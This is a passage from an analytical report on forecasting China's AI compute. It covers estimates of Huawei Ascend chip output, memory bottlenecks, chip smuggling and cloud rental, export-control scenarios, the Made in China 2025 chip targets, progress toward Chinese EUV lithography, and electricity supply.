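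Scoring dated forecasts has the best measured support. In the American forecasting tournament that began in 2011, organisers gave randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training in probability. Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11 percent better than those of the untrained. Scoring also helps identify good forecasters. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70 percent of the top 2 percent of forecasters in one year were still in that group the next, a result luck alone could not produce. The questions in the tournament closed within about a year, so these results are weaker evidence for forecasts that run a decade or more.

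Before using an estimate, a forecaster should write down who gains if it is high and who gains if it is low. The most trustworthy figures come from people who would have preferred a different answer, as the DIA would have in 1985. If there are no such figures, the forecaster should recruit critics on both sides, which the organisers of Team B failed to do.

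## Estimating China's AI computing power

In June 2025 the Commerce Department, which runs America's export controls, said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. In September the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei alone would make 805,000, and called the official number "significantly off the mark" (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). A year later Epoch AI also arrived at about 800,000.

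Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so analysts estimate a total from physical quantities, much as the CIA did with Soviet industry. They then add the foreign chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent abroad, which together may contribute more to the total than Huawei's chips do.

### From wafers to chips

Chip factories print many copies of a circuit on a round silicon wafer and cut it into rectangles called dies. Some dies have a fatal defect, and the share that work is the yield. A finished chip may contain more than one die, so the output of chips is:

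chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

The compute those chips provide is their number multiplied by the performance of each.

Production figures for AI chips are easy to misread because some reports count dies and others count chips. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Huawei's newer chips contain two dies each, so that amounts to about 800,000 chips, about the same as SemiAnalysis's figure for 2025.

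Yield, the share of dies that work, is the hardest input to observe from outside. It falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, yield = e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip with a die of 1.37 square centimetres. If 70 percent of those dies work, *D* is about 0.26. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of dies covering 8 square centimetres would work.

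This model helps explain why Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, is weaker than its main chip for 2025, the Ascend 910C. The table applies the defect rate from the phone example to both chips.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | about 6.65 cm² | about 4 cm² |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | about 80 | about 140 |
| Yield | 18 percent | 35 percent |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
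| Finished chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |

An Ascend 950 has about two-thirds of the computing speed of a 910C, so on these assumptions a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much compute as a wafer of 910Cs. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that the weaker chip could mean China was struggling to produce powerful ones in quantity. He was probably right, but the smaller dies were also a sensible response to that difficulty.

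The arithmetic also suggests that a shortage of wafers did not hold Huawei back. If the table's yields are realistic, 10,000 wafers a month would be enough to make 3 million Ascend 950s a year. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to have capacity for about 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, although phone chips and other companies' AI chips also use that capacity.

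### Why memory became the limit

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks of memory dies that sit next to the processor dies and supply them with data through thousands of fine connections. A 910C takes eight stacks, so a company with processor dies for a million 910Cs but only 4 million stacks can finish 500,000 of them.

Huawei relied on foreign dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make its AI chips in 2024 and 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produced more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei in violation of export controls. Most of the HBM came from Samsung. On 2 December 2024, the United States announced controls on HBM and gave companies until 31 December to comply fully. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues, and China collected about 13 million in all, enough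 for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips.

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out around the end of 2025. They thought CXMT, China's main memory maker, could produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. They concluded that without smuggled memory, Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, although it could have made more than 5 million with enough memory.

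In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, nearly twice as many as in 2025.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

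SemiAnalysis forecast the shortage almost correctly, since 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to its figure, but it was wrong about total output by a factor of five. Smuggling accounts for little of the difference. Half of the chips use an ordinary kind of memory that Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for the leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading the user's prompt, a stage of running a model that needs a lot of calculation but relatively little traffic to and from memory. CIA analysts made a similar mistake about Soviet oil in 1977, when they judged the condition of the wells correctly but underestimated what Moscow could do about it.

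For later years, Epoch AI splits the gap between Huawei and Nvidia into two factors: how much more usable HBM Nvidia has, and how much more compute Nvidia gets from each gigabyte. For these figures, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

| | Nvidia's advantage in HBM | Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | Nvidia's advantage in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
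| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

China's HBM output is growing fast enough to remove most of Huawei's memory shortage by 2028. By then, Nvidia's chips will have improved so much that Huawei's weaker designs will hold it back nearly as much as the memory shortage did. A forecaster who asks only when China will have enough HBM would therefore expect the gap to close much sooner than it is likely to. Epoch AI also tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese factories, and Huawei's output was still only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

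### What counts as one H100

Analysts usually add Chinese and American chips together in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak speed at simple calculations on 8-bit numbers by the speed of Nvidia's H100. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion of these calculations a second and the Ascend 950 about 1,000 trillion, so a 950 counts as about half an H100.

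Huawei and Nvidia build chips with different strengths, so comparisons between them depend on the speed test used, just as comparisons of two countries' output depend on the prices used. The table compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with the B300, a leading Nvidia chip of the Blackwell generation, using Epoch AI's rough prices of $20,000 and $40,000 respectively.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
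|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit calculations (thousand trillion a second) | 2 | 13.5 | 6.75 times |
| H100-equivalents | 0.5 | about 2.5 | 5 times |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 | 2 times |
| 4-bit calculations per dollar | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |

Calculation speed matters most for reading long prompts and for much of training. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of memory, matters most when a model writes its answer piece by piece. Based on Epoch AI's figures for chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in calculation speed and 3.2 percent in memory bandwidth.

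Counting China's legal chip imports in H100-equivalents greatly understates how useful they are for running chatbots. Nvidia sold China the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with export controls, until Washington restricted it in April 2025. Epoch AI counts these sales as 220,000 H100-equivalents. But an H20 has roughly a seventh of an H100's calculating speed, so that figure represents about 1.5 million chips, each with more memory than an H100.

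Even when analysts agree on a unit, they may convert into it at different rates. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation, cites an estimate that China can make the equivalent of 60,000 to 160,000 Blackwell chips a year. Its *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* converts this to 227,400 to 606,400 chips of the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. That is 3.8 Hopper chips per Blackwell, while Epoch AI's researchers use about 2.5. At their rate, the upper figure would be 400,000, about a third lower.

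All these measures rely on chips' specifications. By that standard a 910C equals about 76 percent of an H100, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performed about 60 percent as well. Much of the difference probably comes from software, since Huawei's tools for programming its chips are far less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

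### How errors multiply

An estimate of compute is the product of several inputs, so an error in any of them carries through to the result. For example, an analyst might multiply five inputs that could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction: wafers, yield, the share of chips that survive assembly, performance on paper, and the share of that performance that users get in practice.

If all five errors lean the same way, the result is wrong by a factor of 1.5⁵, or 7.6. If the errors are independent, some will cancel. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and independent errors add up as the square root of the sum of their squares:

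√5 × ln 1.5 = 2.24 × 0.405 = 0.91, and e^0.91 ≈ 2.5

An analyst whose best estimate is 1 million H100-equivalents should expect the true figure to be between 400,000 and 2.5 million. If the errors might all be in the same direction, the range widens to about 130,000 to 7.6 million.

A single belief can bias every input to an estimate in the same direction. An analyst who thinks export controls are working, or who only wants to be careful, may choose low numbers for wafers, yield and performance. If an estimate is the product of five inputs that are each 20 percent too low, it will be about a third of the true value (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Patel and colleagues described their yield assumptions as conservative. Caution is safer when the analyst applies it once, to the final estimate, and says so.

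While a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits output, errors about wafers and yield don't affect the estimate of finished chips, because surplus dies sit in storage. Epoch AI could therefore estimate Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the company's sources of memory, though it had to guess at the smuggled part. Once this memory is plentiful, errors about yield will affect the estimate again.

### Scoring the estimates of Huawei's output

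Several dated estimates now have something to check them against, although that something is itself an estimate.

| Estimate | Year covered | Ascend chips | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | 2025 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 | 800,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000 | 800,000 |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 2025 | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | 800,000 |
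| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 without foreign HBM | 1.5 million |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | 2026 | up to 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 2026 | 1 million (high case 2 million) | 1.5 million |

The agreement between SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI on 2025 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis's data on Chinese memory production. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 has some separate support from a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, though Huawei's plan is not a count of chips shipped either.

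Apart from McGuire's high case for 2026, every estimate that missed was too low. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips with dies from Chinese factories, and nobody outside Huawei knows how many of the 2025 chips used dies from TSMC. But the department also had a reason to prefer a low figure, because it was defending its own controls.

McGuire also supports the controls, as the subtitle of his analysis shows, and his central estimates were too low. But he also published a high case with twice as many chips, which matched Epoch AI's figure for 2025. He attributed to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which is close to the firm's forecast for 2026. If he misread the year, the two sources may only have appeared to agree.

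The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also seems to have underestimated Huawei's 2026 output. According to David Feith's paper for the Hudson Institute, the institute put that output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Epoch AI estimates 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei, or about 350,000 B300s, counting each B300 as 2.5 H100s.

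Yet forecasts of Huawei's size relative to Nvidia held up much better than forecasts of its output. McGuire calculated that even in his high case, Huawei would produce only about 4 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates slightly below 4 percent, and the top of its range is no more than 6 percent. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) explains that Huawei makes a quarter as many chips and each does about a seventh as much, so Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much compute. If Huawei's output were double the estimate, Nvidia would still be more than ten times ahead. A twofold error matters far more to someone asking whether Huawei can supply a particular Chinese company.

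### A data centre seen from above

Analysts can estimate a data centre's computing power from its cooling towers, without relying on anyone's claims. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it from the building usually sits outdoors. Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI used this method to study Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China.

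The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have so few cooling towers that they probably don't contain powerful AI chips, so simply counting buildings would have been misleading. Cottier and Bye included only four buildings, which had dense cooling equipment. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that these buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers.

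They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured ghosts, which appear when something moves while the satellite takes the picture. Three of the four buildings seemed to be in use.

The images couldn't show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling about four months earlier. On that assumption, they estimated that the site held 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the compute in SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

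Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more compute than Huawei will produce in all of 2026. Even the top of the range for Horinger is about an eighth of Colossus 2, so a large error in the Horinger estimate would still leave Colossus 2 well ahead. Cottier and Bye looked for larger sites in the main Chinese hubs and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

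The range for Horinger is wide because the study estimates power from cooling, chips from power and performance from chips, and each step is uncertain. The study is not an independent check on Huawei's output, because the mix of chips comes from Epoch AI's own sales estimates, but it does test whether the sales and cooling estimates are consistent. Horinger would have used about 11 percent of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold, which is plausible for one of China's largest sites. If the share had been half, one of the two estimates would have been wrong.

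Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Anyone with a new satellite image can check whether the cooling equipment for that much computing power has arrived.

China's government also publishes a national total, which reached 788 exaflops by June 2025, counted in 16-bit calculations, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). An H100 does 989 trillion of these calculations a second, so the total equals about 800,000 H100s. The market research firm IDC expected about 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year, or just over 1 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by then. Soviet growth claims were well above outside estimates, but this Chinese figure is not. The figures may be close partly by luck, because the official total may include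 chips that Epoch AI leaves out and may leave out smuggled ones.

### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

Chinese companies can use chips that no Chinese factory made, and the amounts are large beside Huawei's output.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production | 880,000 | Output in 2026 |
| Legal imports of the H20 | 220,000 | From 2024 until April 2025 |
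| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Total to the end of 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1 million (forecast) | 2026 |

The rows can't be added, because they cover different periods and the rented chips stay with their owners abroad.

China can legally import American AI chips only if both governments allow it. In December 2025 Washington decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. McGuire calculated that 3 million of these chips would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could produce annually until at least 2028 or 2029. But AI Central reports that in January 2026 Chinese customs officers were ordered to block the H200. Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese chips at home and to buy Nvidia chips only for operations overseas. A forecast based only on American rules would have been wrong by millions of chips.

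Smugglers leave few records, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it lists every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Courts have not tested most of these claims, so the paper discounts them. It then scales up the total, assuming that investigators found about a quarter of the trade, and reaches an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

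On the Chinese side, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers by how much each sold. Reporters had found dozens of dealers. Many sold dozens of chips a month, and several described deals for hundreds or thousands. With an allowance for buyers who made their own arrangements, this gave about 700,000. Combining the two sets of simulations gave 660,000, roughly a third of the compute in China at the end of 2025.

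The two results support each other, but both depend on guesses. The total is far lower if investigators have found 80 percent of the smuggling than if they have found 10 percent, and the evidence doesn't show which is closer. Other estimates offer less confirmation than they seem to because they share some inputs. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. A ChinaTalk analyst started from that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed some of the center's ranges for the number and size of dealers.

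A model's published weights, the numbers that training produces, can contain evidence of which chips its developer used. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by Will DePue, found that six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group have released since April 2026 contain numerical patterns that match Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies cannot legally import. Earlier models from the same companies match the Hopper generation. This is good evidence that the companies used Blackwells to create the newer models, but it doesn't show how many they used, or whether they smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

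Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad until November 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and many Chinese customers signed contracts for five to seven years. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 Blackwell B200s, which provide about 37,500 H100-equivalents, nearly half as much computing power as Horinger.

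This is also the least certain part of the estimate. Cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that they don't appear to tell the American government either. According to the Russian site ServerNews (2026), the South China Morning Post reported a forecast of 1 million in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Had that forecast come true, Chinese companies would have been renting several times what Huawei makes in a year.

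Patel and colleagues point out two drawbacks of rented chips for China. Beijing won't let companies send large amounts of Chinese data abroad, so foreign data centres suit training better than serving Chinese users. Washington can also cut off access, which it began to do in November.

### A projection that depends on policy

The new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies now need a licence to use advanced chips in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer has an American parent company. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, said the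 rule would bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments (BIS (2026)). The rule also makes it harder for chip manufacturers such as TSMC to accept orders from unapproved chip designers. Huawei obtained its dies through this kind of order.

Forecasts of overseas rental made before that date assumed that the old law would continue. That assumption no longer holds, so forecasters can't score them as right or wrong, and nobody should use them now without adjusting them. The size of the adjustment depends on how many licences the department grants and how well it enforces the rule.

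*Recursive Self-Denial* (Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, Rhodium Group, 2 December 2026) compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent, under two US policy scenarios. In one, President Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies. In the other, Washington enforces the rental rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

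| American compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington bargains | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Washington enforces strictly | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Even the largest of these ratios is smaller than the 25 to 1 ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's. The difference comes mostly from American technology that Chinese firms have bought, smuggled or rented, and from chips made by Huawei's Chinese competitors. The production ratio therefore exaggerates the gap in computing power between the two countries, while the access ratio makes Chinese industry look stronger than it is.

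In 2027 policy matters most, because new Chinese factories take years to build and a licence can change in a day. By 2030 Chinese production matters as much or more. Under strict enforcement, higher Chinese production lowers the ratio from 17 to 5. The ratio is also 5 if Washington bargains and Chinese production disappoints. Reporting only "5 to 1 in 2030" would therefore hide whether China had built its own chip industry or relied on American chips.

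Goujon and Reynolds think a muddled path between the two scenarios is most likely, and the past year's reversals over the H200 and rented chips support that view. A forecaster projecting China's compute to 2030 should therefore give a ratio for each policy and the odds of that policy, and update the odds when policy changes. Separating the ratios from the odds makes it possible to tell later whether a forecast missed because it misjudged factories or governments.

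## Forecasting chipmaking, electricity and data centre construction

Washington can change China's access to American chips in a day, but China's own supply depends on how fast it can build chip factories, power stations and data centres. The CIA faced a similar forecasting problem when it closely tracked Soviet heavy industry, and its work on steel shows the risks of counting capacity.

Soviet steel output passed America's in the 1970s, reaching about 141 million tons in 1975 against 106 million. Yet Noren records that steel shortages held back the Soviet plan for 1971–75, because demand had grown even faster than output. By the CIA's figures, the Soviet economy was about 60 percent the size of the American one, so it used more than twice as much steel per unit of output. Planners set many mills' targets in tons, which mills could meet most easily by making heavy products. Factories that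 needed thin sheet could not get enough, and the country had to import large pipes for its gas pipelines.

CIA analysts forecast capacity well when they considered the investment and infrastructure that factories depend on. In 1954 they studied a Soviet plan for a huge increase in fertiliser output, worked out what it would require, and concluded that the industry could not meet the goals on time. By 1962 the industry was behind schedule, with too little investment and a shortage of equipment, some of it defective.

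### The 70 percent target

In 2015 China's government published an industrial strategy, Made in China 2025. Its best-known goal was to make 70 percent of the country's chips at home by 2025, according to Ding (2020), in *China ‘Unlikely’ to Reach Goal of 70% Self-Sufficiency in Chip Production*. The goal was hard to interpret, and Kim and VerWey (2019), who studied it for the US International Trade Commission, had to fill in missing market projections to work out what it implied for foreign chipmakers.

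IC Insights, an American market research firm, published forecasts that anyone can now check against the results. The table combines figures from IC Insights' *China to Fall Far Short of its "Made-in-China 2025" Goal* (2020), Shen's *China to fall far short of IC self-sufficiency goal by 2025*, and TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025), a later edition of the same research series.

| Year | Chips made in China as a share of its chip market |
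|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.2 percent |
| 2014 | 15.1 percent |
| 2019 | 15.7 percent |
| 2020 | 15.9 percent |
| 2025, official target | 70 percent |
| 2025, forecast made in January 2021 | 19.4 percent |
| 2025, estimate made in November 2025 | 18.4 percent |

IC Insights' *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its "Made in China 2025"* (2021) warned against confusing the size of China's chip market with its ability to make chips. It forecast about $43 billion of output in 2025, in a market of about $223 billion. The estimates for that year are $33.6 billion and $183 billion. Because the firm overestimated both figures, the errors nearly cancelled, and its forecast of output as a share of the market missed by one percentage point, compared with more than fifty for the Made in China 2025 target.

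Even the 18 percent figure overstates Chinese companies' share, because it includes the output of foreign-owned factories in China. Chinese-owned companies supplied only about 6 percent of the market in 2020.

### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasts for solar panels and electric cars missed in the other direction.

| Forecaster | Forecast or target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency, 2009 | 244 gigawatts of solar panels worldwide by 2030 | Passed in 2016 |
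| Chinese government, 2020 | 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power in China by 2030 | Passed in 2024 |
| Chinese government, 2020 | Electric and plug-in hybrid cars to make up about 20 percent of new car sales by 2025 | Nearly half in 2025 |
| China's solar industry association, early 2023 | 95 to 120 gigawatts of new solar panels in China in 2023 | About 217 gigawatts |

The first forecast covers the whole world, but Chinese factories now make more than four-fifths of the panels.

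JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of the AI competition, attributes America's false confidence partly to the belief that China can imitate but not innovate. Elon Musk may have held a similar belief in 2011, when he laughed at a television interviewer's question about the Chinese carmaker BYD. In 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than his company, Tesla. But prejudice can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four forecasts in the table came from China.

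A better explanation is that these products become cheaper as factories make more of them. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 percent each time cumulative world production has doubled, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 percent (0.8¹⁰ = 0.11). Lower prices attract more buyers, whose orders lead to the next doubling. Forecasters who assumed yearly sales would level off overlooked this feedback.

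Chipmakers also learn with practice, but export controls prevent Chinese chipmakers from buying the best machines. Chinese solar companies, by contrast, could buy complete production lines from Europe and America, and Chinese suppliers later learned to make the equipment.

### The phone chip of 2023

In October 2022 Washington restricted sales to China of equipment for making processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below. (These figures once measured part of a transistor but now label generations of chips, with smaller numbers for denser chips.) Less than a year later Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. A few weeks after that, the US Commerce Secretary said she had no evidence of production at scale.

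Specialists had less reason to be surprised. In July 2022 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found that SMIC was already making a simple 7-nanometre chip for mining bitcoin. In July 2023 Reuters reported that research firms expected Huawei to return to the market for 5G phones that year with chips from SMIC. One firm thought fewer than half of the chips would work.

Forecasters could also have found a precedent. TSMC, the market leader, had mass-produced its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 with the older type of lithography machine, which SMIC also owned.

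SMIC then progressed more slowly than expected. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to make 5-nanometre phone chips for Huawei as early as that year, but the phone Huawei released that autumn still had a 7-nanometre processor. SMIC's next-generation process, N+3, appeared in a Huawei phone in late 2025, according to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025).

TechInsights treats SMIC's N+3 process as a sign that the company is close to 5 nanometres, while Epoch AI still calls it a 7-nanometre process. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. A forecast of when China will make "5-nanometre chips" should therefore give a transistor density, or people will still disagree about the result after the date has passed.

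### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer through a lens or a set of mirrors. The smallest feature it can print in one exposure is roughly:

feature size = 0.3 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The best machines China can buy are immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to reach an aperture of 1.35. They can print features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and those with an aperture of 0.33 can print features of about 12 nanometres.

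The finest lines on a 7-nanometre chip are less than 20 nanometres wide. SMIC prints them with DUV light by splitting a pattern into several parts and exposing or etching the wafer repeatedly. Each extra step takes time and can ruin chips. If 20 extra steps each spoiled 2 percent of the chips, about a third would be lost (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

EUV light avoids many of these steps but is very hard to produce. In the machines made by the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a hot gas that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors. Each mirror reflects about 70 percent of the light, so only about 3 percent is left after ten mirrors (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03), and the source must be powerful to make up for the loss. The mirrors must also be extremely smooth.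 If one were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. Only the German company Zeiss makes mirrors this good.

### When will China have an EUV machine?

In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV. TrendForce (2025), citing a December 2025 Reuters report, says Chinese engineers had finished a prototype early that year with parts from old ASML machines. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed its own light source, which it claimed was 90 percent Chinese-made. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubted China could develop a commercially viable machine within ten years.

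| Forecaster | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Prototype makes working chips | 2028 |
| People who spoke to Reuters | Prototype makes working chips | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Its light source is ready for the market | 2029 to 2031 |
| Epoch AI | China produces its own advanced lithography machines | After 2030 |
| Experts cited by Jo | China has a commercially viable EUV machine | After 2036 |

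Most of these forecasts could come true together, because they describe different events. A prototype that prints one good chip in 2029 would be a real achievement but would have almost no effect on China's supply of AI chips that year.

The start-up's light source produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's first machines for volume production had sources of about 250 watts and could print about 125 wafers an hour. If speed rises in proportion to power, a 15-watt machine would print seven or eight an hour. A 5-nanometre wafer needs about 14 EUV exposures, so a machine running 70 percent of the time could finish only about 270 wafers a month.

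ASML's history is the closest precedent for China's effort to build EUV machines. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines went on sale in 2019. China should be faster, because it knows that the method works and has reportedly hired former ASML engineers. But Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once dominated lithography, never mastered EUV. An expert quoted in The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) gave this as a reason to doubt that China would have a mass-production machine by 2028.

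China's work on the older DUV machines shows how long the later stages can take. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist in Seoul, told Jo that he had not yet heard of a Chinese DUV machine announced a few years ago being used in mass production. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China began producing immersion DUV machines only in mid-2026. The target is five machines a year, while ASML makes about 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

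### Wafers at 7 and 5 nanometres

Until China has EUV machines, its output of advanced chips depends on how many wafers SMIC and a few others can process with DUV. Analysts disagree even about the current number. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* sets out the estimates. In early 2026 Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, estimated output of 7- and 5-nanometre chips at under 20,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC was approaching 50,000 in 2025. The Swiss bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 for a wider category that includes 28-nanometre chips.

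Nikkei reported a goal of 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years. How impressive it would be to reach that goal depends on current output. China would have to increase production at least fivefold if Nikkei's own estimate is right, but only double it if SemiAnalysis's is.

SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that some machines the company had bought in advance might not be assembled into production lines in 2026, because it had not yet obtained the other equipment needed. Soviet fertiliser plants had the same problem. An analyst who estimated SMIC's output by counting its lithography machines would overestimate it.

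A second Chinese company, Hua Hong, has reportedly started making 7-nanometre chips, but it is expected to produce only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. TrendForce cites an earlier Financial Times report that China aimed to triple its output of AI processors in 2026. Huawei, the largest producer, is on course to nearly double its output, and would make more if it had enough memory.

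### Will electricity decide the race?

JPMorganChase considers hardware America's clearest advantage but thinks a widening energy gap with China limits that advantage. The gap is large. The table uses figures from the two countries' energy agencies, the Chinese electricity industry's forecast for 2026, and the International Energy Agency's estimates for data centres.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
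| Electricity use in 2025 (kilowatt-hours) | 10.4 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| Increase on 2024 (kilowatt-hours) | about 500 billion | about 100 billion |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | about 540 gigawatts | 53 gigawatts |
| Capacity expected in 2026 | more than 400 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts |
| Data centres' use in 2024 (kilowatt-hours) | about 100 billion | about 180 billion |

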